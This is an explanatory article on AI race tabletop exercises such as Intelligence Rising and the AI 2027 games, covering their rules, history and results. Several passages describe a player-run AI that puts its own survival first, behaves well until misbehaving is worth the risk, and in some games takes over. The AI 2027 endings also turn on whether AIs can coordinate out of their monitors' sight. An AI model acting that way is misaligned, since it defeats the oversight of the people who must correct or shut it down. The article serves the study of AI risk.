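# Tabletop exercises that simulate AI races with misaligned systems

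## What an AI race exercise is and where the practice came from

An AI race exercise is a role-playing simulation of a competition to build very powerful AI. Participants play governments, AI companies and sometimes the AI itself. A session usually takes an afternoon. Researchers began running these exercises in 2017, and players have since included staff of the leading AI companies, congressional aides and journalists.

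In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one of these exercises. A dozen people sit at a conference table, including one who plays the president of the United States, one who plays the chief of staff, and one who represents everybody who works on AI safety. Each half-hour round covers a few months, during which Adler's character grows more capable, including at training its own successors. Before play starts, Adler rolls dice to determine the AI's goals. The resulting character isn't evil, but it will choose its own survival over what is right for humanity if it can't have both. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event listing for a later version from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, includes other roles for a leading AI company's management, the company's safety team, China, and the press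 and public.

### The terms

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation, usually two to five hours long, in which people play decision-makers in an unfolding scenario. Players talk, bargain and announce their actions rather than carrying them out. "Wargame" is the older word, and strictly it means a simulation with opposing sides, where each side's choices change the problem the other faces. People who run AI exercises use the two words loosely, but the difference matters when interpreting results. An exercise in which everyone sits on the same government committee can show how that committee argues, but not how a rival would take advantage of the delay this causes.

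The facilitator runs the exercise, narrates events and usually decides what the players' actions lead to. Deciding outcomes is called adjudication, and facilitators do it by judgement, fixed rules, dice or a mixture. Suppose the person playing China announces an attempt to steal an American company's best model. A facilitator who works by judgement estimates how good the company's security is and declares the result. One who uses dice might put the chance of success at one in three and then roll. Under fixed rules, the rulebook sets the odds in advance. In the Montréal session, the facilitator is called "Reality" and rolls dice only when an outcome is uncertain.

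Adjudication can be very loose. The Endgame, a game by the AI entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix for about 40 players, had no resource system. A game designer who attended a test session in Berkeley complained, in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, that the only limits on a team were its imagination, its sense of its role and the game master's discretion. The people playing OpenAI, for example, could release a new model just by declaring it.

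An AI race is a competition between companies or states to be first to build much more powerful AI. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not approve. This differs from misuse, where the AI does what it is told and the danger comes from the person giving the orders. Players can confuse the two. In the Berkeley test, some were unsure whether the team called "The AI" was a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) acting for itself, or human criminals exploiting models whose safeguards they had broken.

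An alignment warning is evidence or advice, given to players during an exercise, that an AI may be misaligned. It might be a failed test, a memo from a company's safety team or an intelligence report. Warnings are often ambiguous, and players have to decide what to do before they know whether the warning is right.

### Why racing and misalignment interact

Checking whether an AI is misaligned takes time, staff and computing power, and a company in a race wants all of these for its next model. Abecassis (2024) explains in *Race to AGI*, a board-game project about this pressure, that the rewards for being ahead are so large that AI companies struggle to find resources for anything else, including controlling their systems and preventing theft. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, the leading company has two rivals, each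 one month behind. If its safety team found something worrying and took two months to investigate while the rivals kept going, the company would fall to third place. Managers at each company can also tell themselves that the other companies' systems probably have the same flaw, so that pausing would set their own company back without removing the danger. And if AI systems are by then doing much of the research, each month brings more progress than the last, so a pause sets a company back the most when the systems are most dangerous.

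The pressure is worst when the lead is narrow and the warning is unclear. A company with a year's lead could spend two months on checks and still be ahead. Very strong evidence of misalignment also reduces the pressure, since nobody gains by winning with a system that will act against its owner.

### From Prussian wargames to AI crises

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) traces serious role-play back to Prussian wargames of the late 18th century, in which two teams fought over a board that represented territory. The closer ancestor of the AI exercises is the political-military game of the Cold War. In the mid-1950s, Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier ran games at the American research institute RAND in which teams played governments and referees ruled on whether their moves were plausible. Some participants played "Nature" and introduced events that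 no government controls, such as a famine or the death of a leader. By the 1960s the Pentagon was running similar games for senior officials. The facilitator called "Reality" in Montréal does much the same job as Goldhamer and Speier's referees and "Nature" combined.

Avin and colleagues justify using role-play in AI research with a test from the policy scholar Edward Parson. He held that role-play suits problems where outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, where the available choices are poorly known, and where many complex organisations may have to work together. An AI race fits this description well, which is a good reason to expect a lone forecaster to struggle with it, but a weaker reason to expect a group of role-players to forecast it correctly.

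The AI branch of the practice goes back to July 2017, when Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge visited the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford. Avin, Cotton-Barratt and Page informally played out a future with advanced AI. The exercise "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's history of the game that grew out of it.

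For the next two years, Avin and collaborators ran free-form versions. Players chose their own roles and did whatever they could think of, and the results depended heavily on how the facilitator thought the world works. A game lasted four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. By early 2020 there had been more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that this freedom made it difficult to find patterns, because the games covered so many different scenarios.

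Design workshops at Oxford in 2019 and 2020 helped turn the role-play into Intelligence Rising, a game with set roles, written rules and a technology tree, a chart showing which research advances must come before others. According to CSER, the rules made sessions more consistent, let a wider range of people take part fully and required less expertise from the facilitator. A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has overseen the game since 2022. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues later drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games for a study in the journal *Futures*, which is still the largest published set of observations of how people play an AI race.

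A second family of exercises came from forecasters. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. AI Futures Project's *About Us* says that more than a dozen tabletop exercises, with hundreds of participants, influenced the scenario, and puts the number of runs at over 30. The scenario also shaped the exercise, which opened partway through the *AI 2027* story, with China already running a stolen copy of the leading American system. So when a game ends much as *AI 2027* does, the result doesn't independently confirm the scenario. The designers have since moved the starting point, and the Montréal version begins in January 2028.

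In 2025 and 2026, a different format spread, modelled on a government crisis meeting. *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology led in Washington in April 2025, where participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. RAND had by then returned to the subject with its "Day After" games, which put players on a simulated National Security Council. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario, and a companion report, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), covers four runs of another, about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The method reached European governments in 2026. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions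 with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

These crisis exercises tend to have more realistic casting than the race games, since officials play roles close to their own jobs. But the players mostly decide how a single government should respond to one emergency, so the exercises reveal less about how rivals react to each other over several years. Some also involve misuse rather than misalignment, such as the European sessions, in which criminals exploited an AI model for cyberattacks. Companies have taken up the format too. In October 2026, Wilkins reported in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that leading AI companies were running war games about a public backlash against their products.

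### Board and computer games

A few hobby games with public rules or playable versions model an AI race in which the AI can turn out misaligned, though most are free and small. The clearest case is Superintelligence, a 2018 modification of the computer strategy game Civilization V. Players research machine learning, build AI laboratories and try to be first to superintelligence, as GameWatcher's *Cambridge researchers create Skynet within Civilization V* (2018) explains. If there is too little investment in safety research, a rogue superintelligence destroys humanity and the game immediately ends in a loss, according to CSER, which released the modification. Avin managed that project too, so it and Intelligence Rising did not arise independently. Abecassis's playable prototype casts players as American AI companies competing for prestige and income, who can be overtaken by foreign adversaries,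 lose control to the US government or lose control of a rogue AI. Contrary Research, part of a venture capital firm, published online the rules of a game for a retreat, with five teams, an AI system as game master and a misaligned AI in the scenario. *AGI development role playing game* gives free rules for a game similar to Intelligence Rising that can be played at home, with 8 to 20 players in four groups with secret goals. *The Treacherous Turn*, an open-source role-playing game, drops the race between companies and has all the players scheme together as one misaligned AI. None of these games is much use as evidence about real companies or governments, because their designers chose the rules that decide the outcome, such as the one that makes players lose the Civilization game if safety is neglected.

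### Three views of what the exercises are worth

Some people take the results as a preview of a real race. Axios reported in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) that six years of Intelligence Rising had validated growing alarm about runaway competition. Others value the exercises mainly as preparation and teaching. In *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND presents the hundreds of simulations it has run as a way for policymakers to practise decisions before a crisis. Sceptics answer that the results reflect the rules and the players, so a game in which everyone races may show only that its designers and players expected a race.

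## How Intelligence Rising is played

In Intelligence Rising, players run two governments and two technology companies for about a decade of simulated time. Each round covers two years. A session takes about four hours with four to twelve players, according to CSER. The fullest published account of the rules is *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025). It describes the online version, whose core rules barely changed between 2020 and 2024. The designers' introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, add the dice rules and the exact conditions for winning and losing.

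### Teams and turns

The two governments are the United States and China. The companies in the slides are Alphabet, which owns Google, and the Chinese technology company Tencent, but other games have used Microsoft or Baidu. Most teams have two or three people. The designers tried other kinds of team in the early free-form games, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams with no advanced AI research, and no authority over anyone else's, found little to do and rarely changed the outcome.

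Each team has four scores. Hard power is military force. Soft power is influence, which a team can use to shape public opinion, attract researchers or get laws passed. Cyber power covers hacking and defending against it. Budget is money, which a team can spend to raise its other scores. Teams also have AI talent, a stock of research capacity that represents researchers, data and computing power.

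A turn lasts about half an hour. Teams first negotiate with each other, in public or in private. Then each team commits to two policy actions and decides what its AI talent will work on, without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator resolves all the choices together and describes how the world has changed. Because teams commit simultaneously, a team can't wait to see whether a rival keeps its word before deciding whether to keep its own.

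A policy action can be anything the players think of, such as passing a law, blockading a port or bribing a rival's engineers. Because each team is limited to two, an American team facing an election, a wave of unemployment and a Chinese cyberattack has to leave one of them alone. Under the rules in the slides, at least one of the two actions must be public. A team can keep the other secret by telling only the facilitator, who resolves it privately. Research can be secret too.

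When an outcome is uncertain, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 is a success. For research, the early tabletop version that Avin and colleagues describe used one die for each unit of talent on a project. The slides don't specify how many successes an action needs. If one is enough, *n* dice succeed with probability 1 − (2/3)^*n*, which is 33% for one die, 56% for two, 80% for four and 91% for six. In that case, a team that puts all its talent into one project is likely to succeed, but the last few units add little and could have given a second project a decent chance.

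### The technology tree and its side effects

The first technology tree was a wide chart of research topics that players worked through from left to right. It gave them too many options, and Avin and colleagues saw players pick at random, settle quickly for something good enough, or aim straight for one distant technology. The online version has two lanes. One represents progress in language and in modelling the world, and the other represents progress in training AI by trial and error (reinforcement learning) in increasingly complex environments. Both lanes climb through numbered levels, and the tree has four levels.

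Basic research unlocks products and capabilities, and each card lists what a team gains. In the sample cards on the slides, a first-level paper called "General Language Model" adds one point of talent, a product that continues a user's text adds one point of budget, and a capability for automated propaganda adds one point of soft power. The talent bonus matters most in a race because it can go straight into the next piece of research, so a team that gets ahead early tends to speed up.

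The designers set AI progress in the game to run faster than their own median forecasts because they wanted players to take rapid change seriously. The short timeline also kept the world's politics recognisable to the end. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that, to their chagrin, the faster timeline turned out to be surprisingly accurate.

New applications also bring "concerns", which are harmful consequences that the designers wrote in advance. Disinformation and unemployment are typical. Players can spend actions on reducing a concern, and if nobody does, global stability falls. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and commonly drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The company that launches a product keeps the extra budget, but the loss of stability affects every team, and dealing with it usually takes half of a government's actions for the turn.

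### Elections and treaties

The United States, unlike China, holds an election every two turns, which is four years of game time. The facilitator decides it with a dice roll, adjusted for factors such as the economy, civil unrest or foreign interference. If the presidency changes party, the same players have to portray the new president, who may abandon treaties they negotiated earlier in the game.

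Teams can agree to anything during negotiations, including a treaty to slow down AI development. Facilitators can then use an optional rule called the defection check. The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to cheat, and indicates how easy cheating would be. That depends on how much effort the parties put into verifying each other's compliance. Cheating is easy if the teams wrote the treaty in the last five minutes of a round. Inspectors and monitoring make it harder, but they take time and actions that the teams could have used for something else.

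### How the game ends

According to the slides, a team wins if it gets one of its four powers three points above the next highest and holds that lead for a full turn, or if it safely develops a transformative technology. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if anyone develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures. The slides list no shared victory, so a team that prevents a disaster by persuading the whole world to stop building advanced AI doesn't win by doing so.

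The technology is radically transformative AI, which CSER defines as AI that could cause practically irreversible change, broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and extreme enough to alter even the measures people use for human progress. In the game, basic research at the fourth level of the tree leads to two possible systems, and either one counts as radically transformative AI. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the game means a single system that acts in pursuit of goals. The second is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), an idea from the researcher Eric Drexler in which many specialised systems together do what a general one could, with no single agent in charge.

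When a team deploys either system, the facilitator makes a safety roll to determine whether it is safe. In almost all games, the facilitator first offers the team an explicit choice to delay. If several teams deploy in the same turn, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe result leads to a bad ending for everyone, including a company that has spent years on safety.

The technology tree includes safety technologies as well as ordinary ones, and a team that reaches the end without all the safety technologies has worse odds on its roll. Safety projects compete with the rest of the tree for talent. One team's safety work doesn't automatically protect the others, because the team may keep its results secret, and a rival that gets them may lack the time or skill to build them into a different system.

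Neither Gruetzemacher and colleagues nor the slides give the number a team needs on the safety roll, or how much each safety technology adds. Even if everyone obeys a treaty and deployment is postponed until the builders are very confident, the game typically still ends in a roll. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the roll represents the difficulty of both governing AI effectively across the world and finding reliable ways to make the system safe.

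No one plays the AI, unlike in the exercise Adler described. Players deciding whether to deploy mostly weigh odds. An exercise built around alignment warnings would instead give them a particular system that had behaved oddly in a test.

### A turn from start to finish

The following example turn, including all the numbers, is invented. It is the fourth turn of a game between the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Global stability is 5. Alphabet launched an office-automation product last turn, which created a concern about unemployment. Alphabet is one step away from the research that makes AGI possible.

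During negotiations, the American team proposes a treaty that bars work on the fourth level of the technology tree until all parties agree on safety tests. The other three teams accept. They discuss inspections but run out of time to set any up. Each team then commits.

| Team | First policy action | Second policy action | AI talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signs the treaty (public) | Retrains displaced workers, using 3 budget (public) | 1 on safety (public) |
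| China | Signs the treaty (public) | Hacks Alphabet to steal research, using 4 cyber power (secret) | 2 on safety (public) |
| Alphabet | Signs the treaty (public) | Strengthens its network, using 2 cyber power (public) | 1 on safety (public), 4 on fourth-level research (secret) |
| Tencent | Signs the treaty (public) | Recruits researchers abroad, using 2 budget (public) | 3 on an automated persuasion tool (public) |

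In this example, the facilitator rolls one die for each point a team has committed, and the team needs only one success unless another team is resisting.

The round begins with a defection check by the facilitator, who tells each team privately that cheating would be easy because the treaty has no inspections. Three teams comply with the treaty, but Alphabet cheats, as its research allocation had already implied.

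The dice for the retraining programme come up 2, 3 and 5, which is one success and removes the unemployment concern. Tencent rolls 1 and 4 for its recruitment drive, which fails, and 2, 2 and 6 for its persuasion tool, which succeeds. Tencent gains a point of soft power, and a new concern about mass manipulation appears. Nobody has an action left to deal with it, so global stability falls to 4.

The United States rolls a 4 for its safety project and Alphabet rolls a 3 for its own, so both projects fail. China rolls a 1 and a 5 and completes one safety technology, which it publishes.

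Alphabet's secret project rolls 1, 2, 5 and 6 and succeeds, so Alphabet can build AGI on the next turn. The Chinese hackers roll 2, 3, 5 and 6, for two successes, against Alphabet's defence of 1 and 5, for one, so they get in. Both events happened during the same two years, and the dice don't determine which came first. If the break-in came early, China gets some half-finished work. This facilitator rules that it came late, so China gets the whole breakthrough, along with proof that Alphabet broke the treaty.

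Two turns have passed since the last American election, so the facilitator holds another. The retraining programme was popular, so the facilitator gives the president's party a four-in-six chance of staying in office. The die shows a 5, and the party loses. The American players will begin the next turn as a president who campaigned against the treaty.

The public news covers the election, the retraining programme, Tencent's new tool and China's safety research. Alphabet learns privately that its project worked, as China does about what it has stolen. The Americans know about neither and think the treaty is holding.

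China now has to decide whether to expose Alphabet, attack it or build the system itself. Suppose both China and Alphabet deploy next turn. The facilitator switches to a ten-sided die for the safety roll and tells Alphabet it needs a 4 or higher, a 70% chance. China has more safety research but is rushing to deploy a system it didn't design, so it needs a 6 or higher, a 50% chance. The ending is good only if both rolls succeed, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. If China had stayed out, the chance would have been 70%. Anyone who joins the race now lowers the chance of a good ending for everybody, including themselves, unless their system is certain to be safe.

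### What the rules leave to the facilitator

Much of that turn depended on judgement. The written rules set the number of actions each team gets, the structure of the tree and the conditions that end the game. The facilitator decides what a free-form action achieves, what the president's chances are, and how events form a story. Facilitators can also introduce developments from outside the four teams, such as a start-up's breakthrough. Even if every player team has agreed to stop, the facilitator can announce that someone else has made the next discovery.

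Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators differed in how they handled the nationalisation of a company and how they decided how safe an advanced AI system was. When an American government team tries to take over a company, for example, the facilitator may require extra rolls for opposition in Congress and for the company's legal challenge. Chinese teams usually find nationalisation easier, because the facilitator sets its difficulty based on a belief about the two countries.

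Safety is the more serious case, because it can decide whether humanity survives the game. Two groups could make the same choices and do the same safety research but face different odds because they had different facilitators. The three facilitators in the study compared notes and adjusted the materials as they went, which probably made their rulings more alike. Because they did this, their experiences also aren't independent.

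### The versions of the game

CSER lists five versions of Intelligence Rising: a tabletop role-play, an online role-play, an educational board game, a free-form game for large groups, and a free-form game for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

The free-form games have the fewest rules. In some of the early ones, the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to work out a role and the questions the player wanted to explore. Avin and colleagues asked players to be realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, about one action in ten should be one that the player thinks the real person would have only a 10% chance of taking. Afterwards the facilitator revealed the secrets, and players could dispute how the facilitator had resolved their actions. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended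 in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a fairly contented public and reports that somebody had built AGI. Sources in the story were anywhere from 25% to 75% confident that it was safe.

The first tabletop version, from 2019, had eight named roles. Each government had a president and a defence chief, and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory, so teammates could disagree. This version tracked "world chaos", where the later game tracks global stability. The online version followed in 2020, when the pandemic stopped people from meeting in person, and ran mainly on Google Slides and the chat service Discord. This redesign added the two-lane tree, the concerns and the formal conditions for winning and losing.

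In-person games resumed in 2022, often with players sitting around a table and using the online materials on laptops or phones. Facilitators found players more engaged and inventive in the same room, and the whole story easier to track. They didn't think the format directly changed how the stories went.

The largest change since then is the policy tree, which the designers introduced in 2023 to reflect research on governing the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games that used it from their study, so their findings about slow and unimaginative governments come from games where players had to think up their own policies. At a participant's request, the designers also created a separate rule for computing power, which had previously been part of the talent score.

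The teams have changed with the industry. By March 2025, Axios was describing teams that represented companies such as OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with Google or another company added if enough people took part. A full game took four to five hours and an abbreviated one about three. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, said they had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it, but that it didn't work.

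Players have also adapted the game. The home version in *AGI development role playing game* has five rounds, each representing three years, and allows every group one private action and two public ones. It also adds a team for the AI alignment community.

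## How the AI 2027 exercises are played

In the AI Futures Project's exercises, a person plays the AI, and a dice roll near the start determines the AI's goals. AI advances by default on the schedule in the *AI 2027* scenario, so players spend their turns deciding how to respond to progress instead of choosing research from a technology tree.

### The scenario and its two endings

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, and DeepCent, a Chinese rival about six months behind. China steals one of OpenBrain's systems. By April 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any human, and by the end of the year AIs are better than people at everything. The story has two endings, and Scott Alexander, a co-author, explains in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that much depends on how the AIs communicate. In the "race" ending,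 they stop reasoning in English and exchange raw streams of numbers. This makes them more capable, but researchers can no longer see what they are planning. They turn out to be misaligned, and humanity dies. In the "slowdown" ending, companies accept weaker systems that still reason in English, and use older AIs, which are too simple to plot, to read everything they write. The monitored AIs never manage to coordinate against their owners, and they help to invent better alignment methods. Even this ending has a downside. *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's 2026 follow-up, sums up the earlier prediction as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power".

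Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending, repeatedly asking what would happen next, then scrapping the draft and starting again. They wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same premises.

AI Futures Project drew on approximately 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people for *AI 2027*, according to the scenario's website. That fits with the figures on the project's *About Us* page if some of the exercises counted there took place after the scenario was written. The team says the exercises helped it think about how the arrival of AGI might go. It also drew on trend extrapolation, expert interviews and experience of working at OpenAI.

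The exercises probably mattered most for the later part of the story. The forecast up to the end of 2026 relies heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI systems start to accelerate AI research, and AI 2027 describes events as much less predictable. Nobody can work out from a trend line whether a president would take over an AI company, but a person playing the president in an exercise at least has to make that decision.

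### Setting up a game

The original exercise begins in April 2027 of the scenario. AI Futures Project chose that date because it is the last point that the team feels is anything like a robust prediction. The team thinks that governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before somebody automates the work of a research engineer, and that no company's security is likely to be good enough to keep China out. From then on, governments will consider extreme moves.

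This choice saves players a lot of time, but it also decides some events in advance. Players can't pass a law in 2025 or protect the model before China steals it. If they then struggle to stop a race, the game has shown how difficult it is to stop one late, after the theft.

The organisers say a session takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, though a player commenting on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* remembered one that took more than six hours. Four hours fits at most eight half-hour rounds like those in Adler's game. If each round covers three months, the game spans at most two years, the same period as a single turn of Intelligence Rising. At that pace, players have time to argue about one decision by one company, but not to finish a treaty that takes three years to negotiate.

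The roles vary between exercises. *AI 92 Behind the Curve* describes an early version, set during a rapid acceleration of AI in 2026 and played at a conference in Berkeley in November 2024. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz played OpenAI, another participant played the US president, and a third played NATO and the American allies. The allies' player kept joking about how irrelevant those countries had made themselves. Intelligence Rising's designers had noticed the same problem with teams outside the race.

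Mowshowitz began the game as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The US then combined its AI companies into one project, and Altman and Elon Musk fought for control of it. Altman lost on a die roll, so Mowshowitz played Musk for the rest of the game.

That kind of ruling keeps the game moving, but it limits how much a clever plan can achieve. The player who remembered a session of more than six hours wished the simulation could respond accurately to creative strategies, but it depended on quick decisions by a game master who was short of time. If the Chinese player proposes a scheme to hide computer chips in ordinary office buildings, a game master with ten other players waiting has perhaps a minute to decide how many chips inspectors would find.

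### Rolling for the AI's goals

The AI's goals come from a distribution that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two. The combinations are useful because they make the AI harder to classify. The other players can easily recognise an AI that wants to kill everyone as an enemy once they discover its plans, but one that wants both to help people and to gain more power might be a good partner for most of the game.

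In Intelligence Rising, the safety roll comes only when a team deploys its system, whereas in the AI Futures exercises the AI has a character from early on. The other players have to find out what that character is. They can test, question or restrict the AI, but the AI player can behave well until misbehaving is worth the risk.

This procedure makes it difficult to learn much from the endings alone. Suppose the dice make the AI misaligned with probability *p*, and the players fail to stop a misaligned AI with probability *q*. If aligned AIs never take over, the share of games that end in a takeover is *p* × *q*. That share is 40% whether *p* is 80% and *q* is 50% or *p* is 50% and *q* is 80%, even though the players in the first case are much better at stopping misaligned AIs. The designers chose *p*, so learning anything about *q* requires knowing what the dice showed in each game.

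The Berkeley game ended well, which Mowshowitz attributes to the AI's initial dice roll, which produced something close to "true morality". The players agreed on a pause near the end, but it was too loose to work. Mowshowitz thinks a misaligned AI was much more likely in such a scenario and would have led to disaster, because it would presumably have prevented any pause strict enough to work.

Mowshowitz also became more convinced that companies would end up trusting their AIs without knowing whether they were aligned, because each company expects its rivals to hand decisions to AI and doesn't want to lose to them. To be trusted, an AI would only have to seem helpful. Another lesson was how much the course of the game depended on assumptions about technology, such as when AIs become superhumanly persuasive.

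### Adler's afternoon as the AI

In June 2025, Adler wrote about playing the AI in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*. A facilitator from the *AI 2027* team ran the game. AI abilities grew at the scenario's pace, but the players were free to reach an ending that wasn't in it. Each participant played somebody with influence over AI, drawing on experience in fields such as AI and national security. The aim was to steer events towards peace or, if that failed, to learn from the failure.

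The dice gave Adler a self-preserving AI that was only mildly misaligned compared with the one in the race ending of *AI 2027*. It has no obvious reason to fight people who are happy to leave it running, but conflict begins when someone wants to shut it down. In a race, a company could easily want to do so for commercial reasons, to replace an old model with a better one. The character also gets better at training its successors, so whoever plays it may have to decide whether the old model has survived if the new one has different values.

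Adler valued the role because it showed what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI. A player who normally works on safety has to see the other people in the room as potential obstacles or allies, and notice which of them could switch the system off. But Adler also points out that a real superintelligence could probably come up with better plans than Adler did. This problem gets worse each round, because the character becomes more intelligent but is still played by the same person.

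### A worried America and a worried China

The organisers have also run versions in which one government is much wiser than they expect a real one to be. One player took part in two of these, "Plan A" and "Optimal China", and published a comparison. In Plan A, the US government was competent, took the danger of AI very seriously and led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In Optimal China, the Chinese government was competent and worried instead, but it failed to get a pause and the AIs won easily.

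Plan A is also the name of the proposal in *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present as a recommendation, not a prediction. Tabletop exercises also helped inform it. In the published version, the US and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), explains that the scenario assumes that America acts wisely but requires its rivals to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when they have a reason to. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues think China would plausibly agree to the deal because it shares some of America's worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

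The player also explains the different results by what each country can expect without a deal. America has more computing power and international influence, so it probably wins the race, with some risk that the AI takes over. China will therefore accept almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future. In the Plan A game, it made a counterproposal but couldn't get economic partners such as Brazil to back it, because they were afraid to oppose the US. China has far less to bargain with when it is the one worried about a takeover, because if the US government and the leading American company don't share that worry, China has nothing they want.

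To illustrate the asymmetry with invented numbers, suppose America and China are dividing the benefits of advanced AI. In a race, America has a 90% chance of getting everything and China has a 10% chance. A deal removes the risk of an AI takeover. A government that ignores this risk values racing at its chance of winning, while one that puts the risk at 50% values racing at half that.

| Variant | What racing is worth to the US | What racing is worth to China | Chinese shares that both would accept |
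|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (only the US is worried) | 45% | 10% | 10% to 55% |
| Optimal China (only China is worried) | 90% | 5% | 5% to 10% |

Worry on the American side opens up a wide range of deals, because America gives up a gamble that it now considers much less valuable, whereas worry on the Chinese side only makes China willing to accept a little less. In Optimal China, the Chinese government also considered American dominance of AI unacceptable. A 10% share looks a lot like American dominance, so even the narrow range of deals in the table may disappear.

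Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, agreed that China's position was rough but thought its player could have been bolder, especially by pushing harder for a deal early on. China might, for example, make racing less attractive to America by threatening its data centres. Kokotajlo wanted to play the variant again to see whether China could win that way.

China also had little time. The game started about nine months before superintelligence, which is three rounds if each round covers three months. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A's inspections would take one to two years to prepare. Even if the Chinese government had won the argument on the first day, it would still have needed a cruder way to check that everybody had stopped, such as switching off whole data centres.

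The AI in Optimal China wanted power but had ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests missed this. It also cared about following its specification, a company's document on how its model should behave. The players used OpenAI's real one as a reference. The AI put principles such as human rights first and the system prompt, an operator's standing instructions to the model, second. So when a power struggle broke out inside an American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions.

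A single player had to represent a huge number of AI systems, which had different instructions and sometimes came into conflict. One reader objected that a realistic future would contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals. The reply was that a few groups had most of the resources. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres made up about 20% of the world's AI population at the start and slightly over half at one point. The five largest groups controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The public's own AIs could cause trouble and raise the alarm, but they didn't change the result.

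At one point, conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, more important. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 4 a month, each month's production increases the total by 4%. If missiles destroy 60 of those units, the same production increases the total by 10%. The player suggested that a new type of AI that needed a new type of chip could have a similar effect, since existing chips would lose much of their value.

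The comparison is based on one game of each variant. The AI's goals were drawn at random, so the humans may have faced a more dangerous AI in one game than in the other. The bargaining explanation doesn't depend much on the draw, because it concerns whether the humans could agree to pause, but it does depend on the instruction that made one government unusually wise. Plan A is evidence that a determined American government might get China to agree, at least when a person plays China. It isn't evidence about how likely such a government is.

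### What the organisers and players have published

The AI Futures Project has described the range of outcomes without publishing a full tally. Most games end with superintelligence, sometimes aligned and sometimes not. In some, governments fail to pay attention and cede power to the leading company. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate into a third world war. According to the description of Win-Win's interview *Daniel Kokotajlo*, which doesn't give a number, many of the games end with one person taking over the world.

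Individual accounts add some detail. Krueger's *Could a Single Rogue AI Destroy Humanity* describes a game in Washington in which the players shut down a rogue AI worldwide and still lost. But the games described in these accounts may not be typical, because people choose whether to write about their games and are probably more likely to do so after a dramatic defeat than after inconclusive diplomacy.

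Many games take place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what happened but not who was there or who said what. The player who compared Plan A with Optimal China couldn't reveal which role they had played or with whom. The rule makes it easier for officials and company staff to speak freely, but readers can't tell whether a former diplomat or a graduate student was playing China. The project also lets other groups ask to run the exercise themselves, so a complete tally would have to include their results.

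## The case that the games show how an AI race would unfold

The case that games preview a real race depends mostly on Intelligence Rising, which has a much fuller published record than the AI 2027 exercises. Its facilitators have run the game for students in Singapore, staff of an insurance company in France and people at AI companies. If groups this different keep making the same choices, the cause is probably their situation rather than their personalities. Real leaders in an AI race would be in a similar situation, so they might well make the same choices.

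The facilitators themselves make a slightly weaker claim. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as mainly a teaching tool, but they also think it is useful for exploring plausible futures because players can attempt anything.

### How the facilitators gathered their evidence

The study covers 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. Avin facilitated 20, James Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, and some had more than one facilitator. Five games, with 20 to 60 participants each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38, usually with 8 to 12 people. Seven of these were for university courses, seven for think tanks or other nonprofits, four for AI companies and two for insurance companies.

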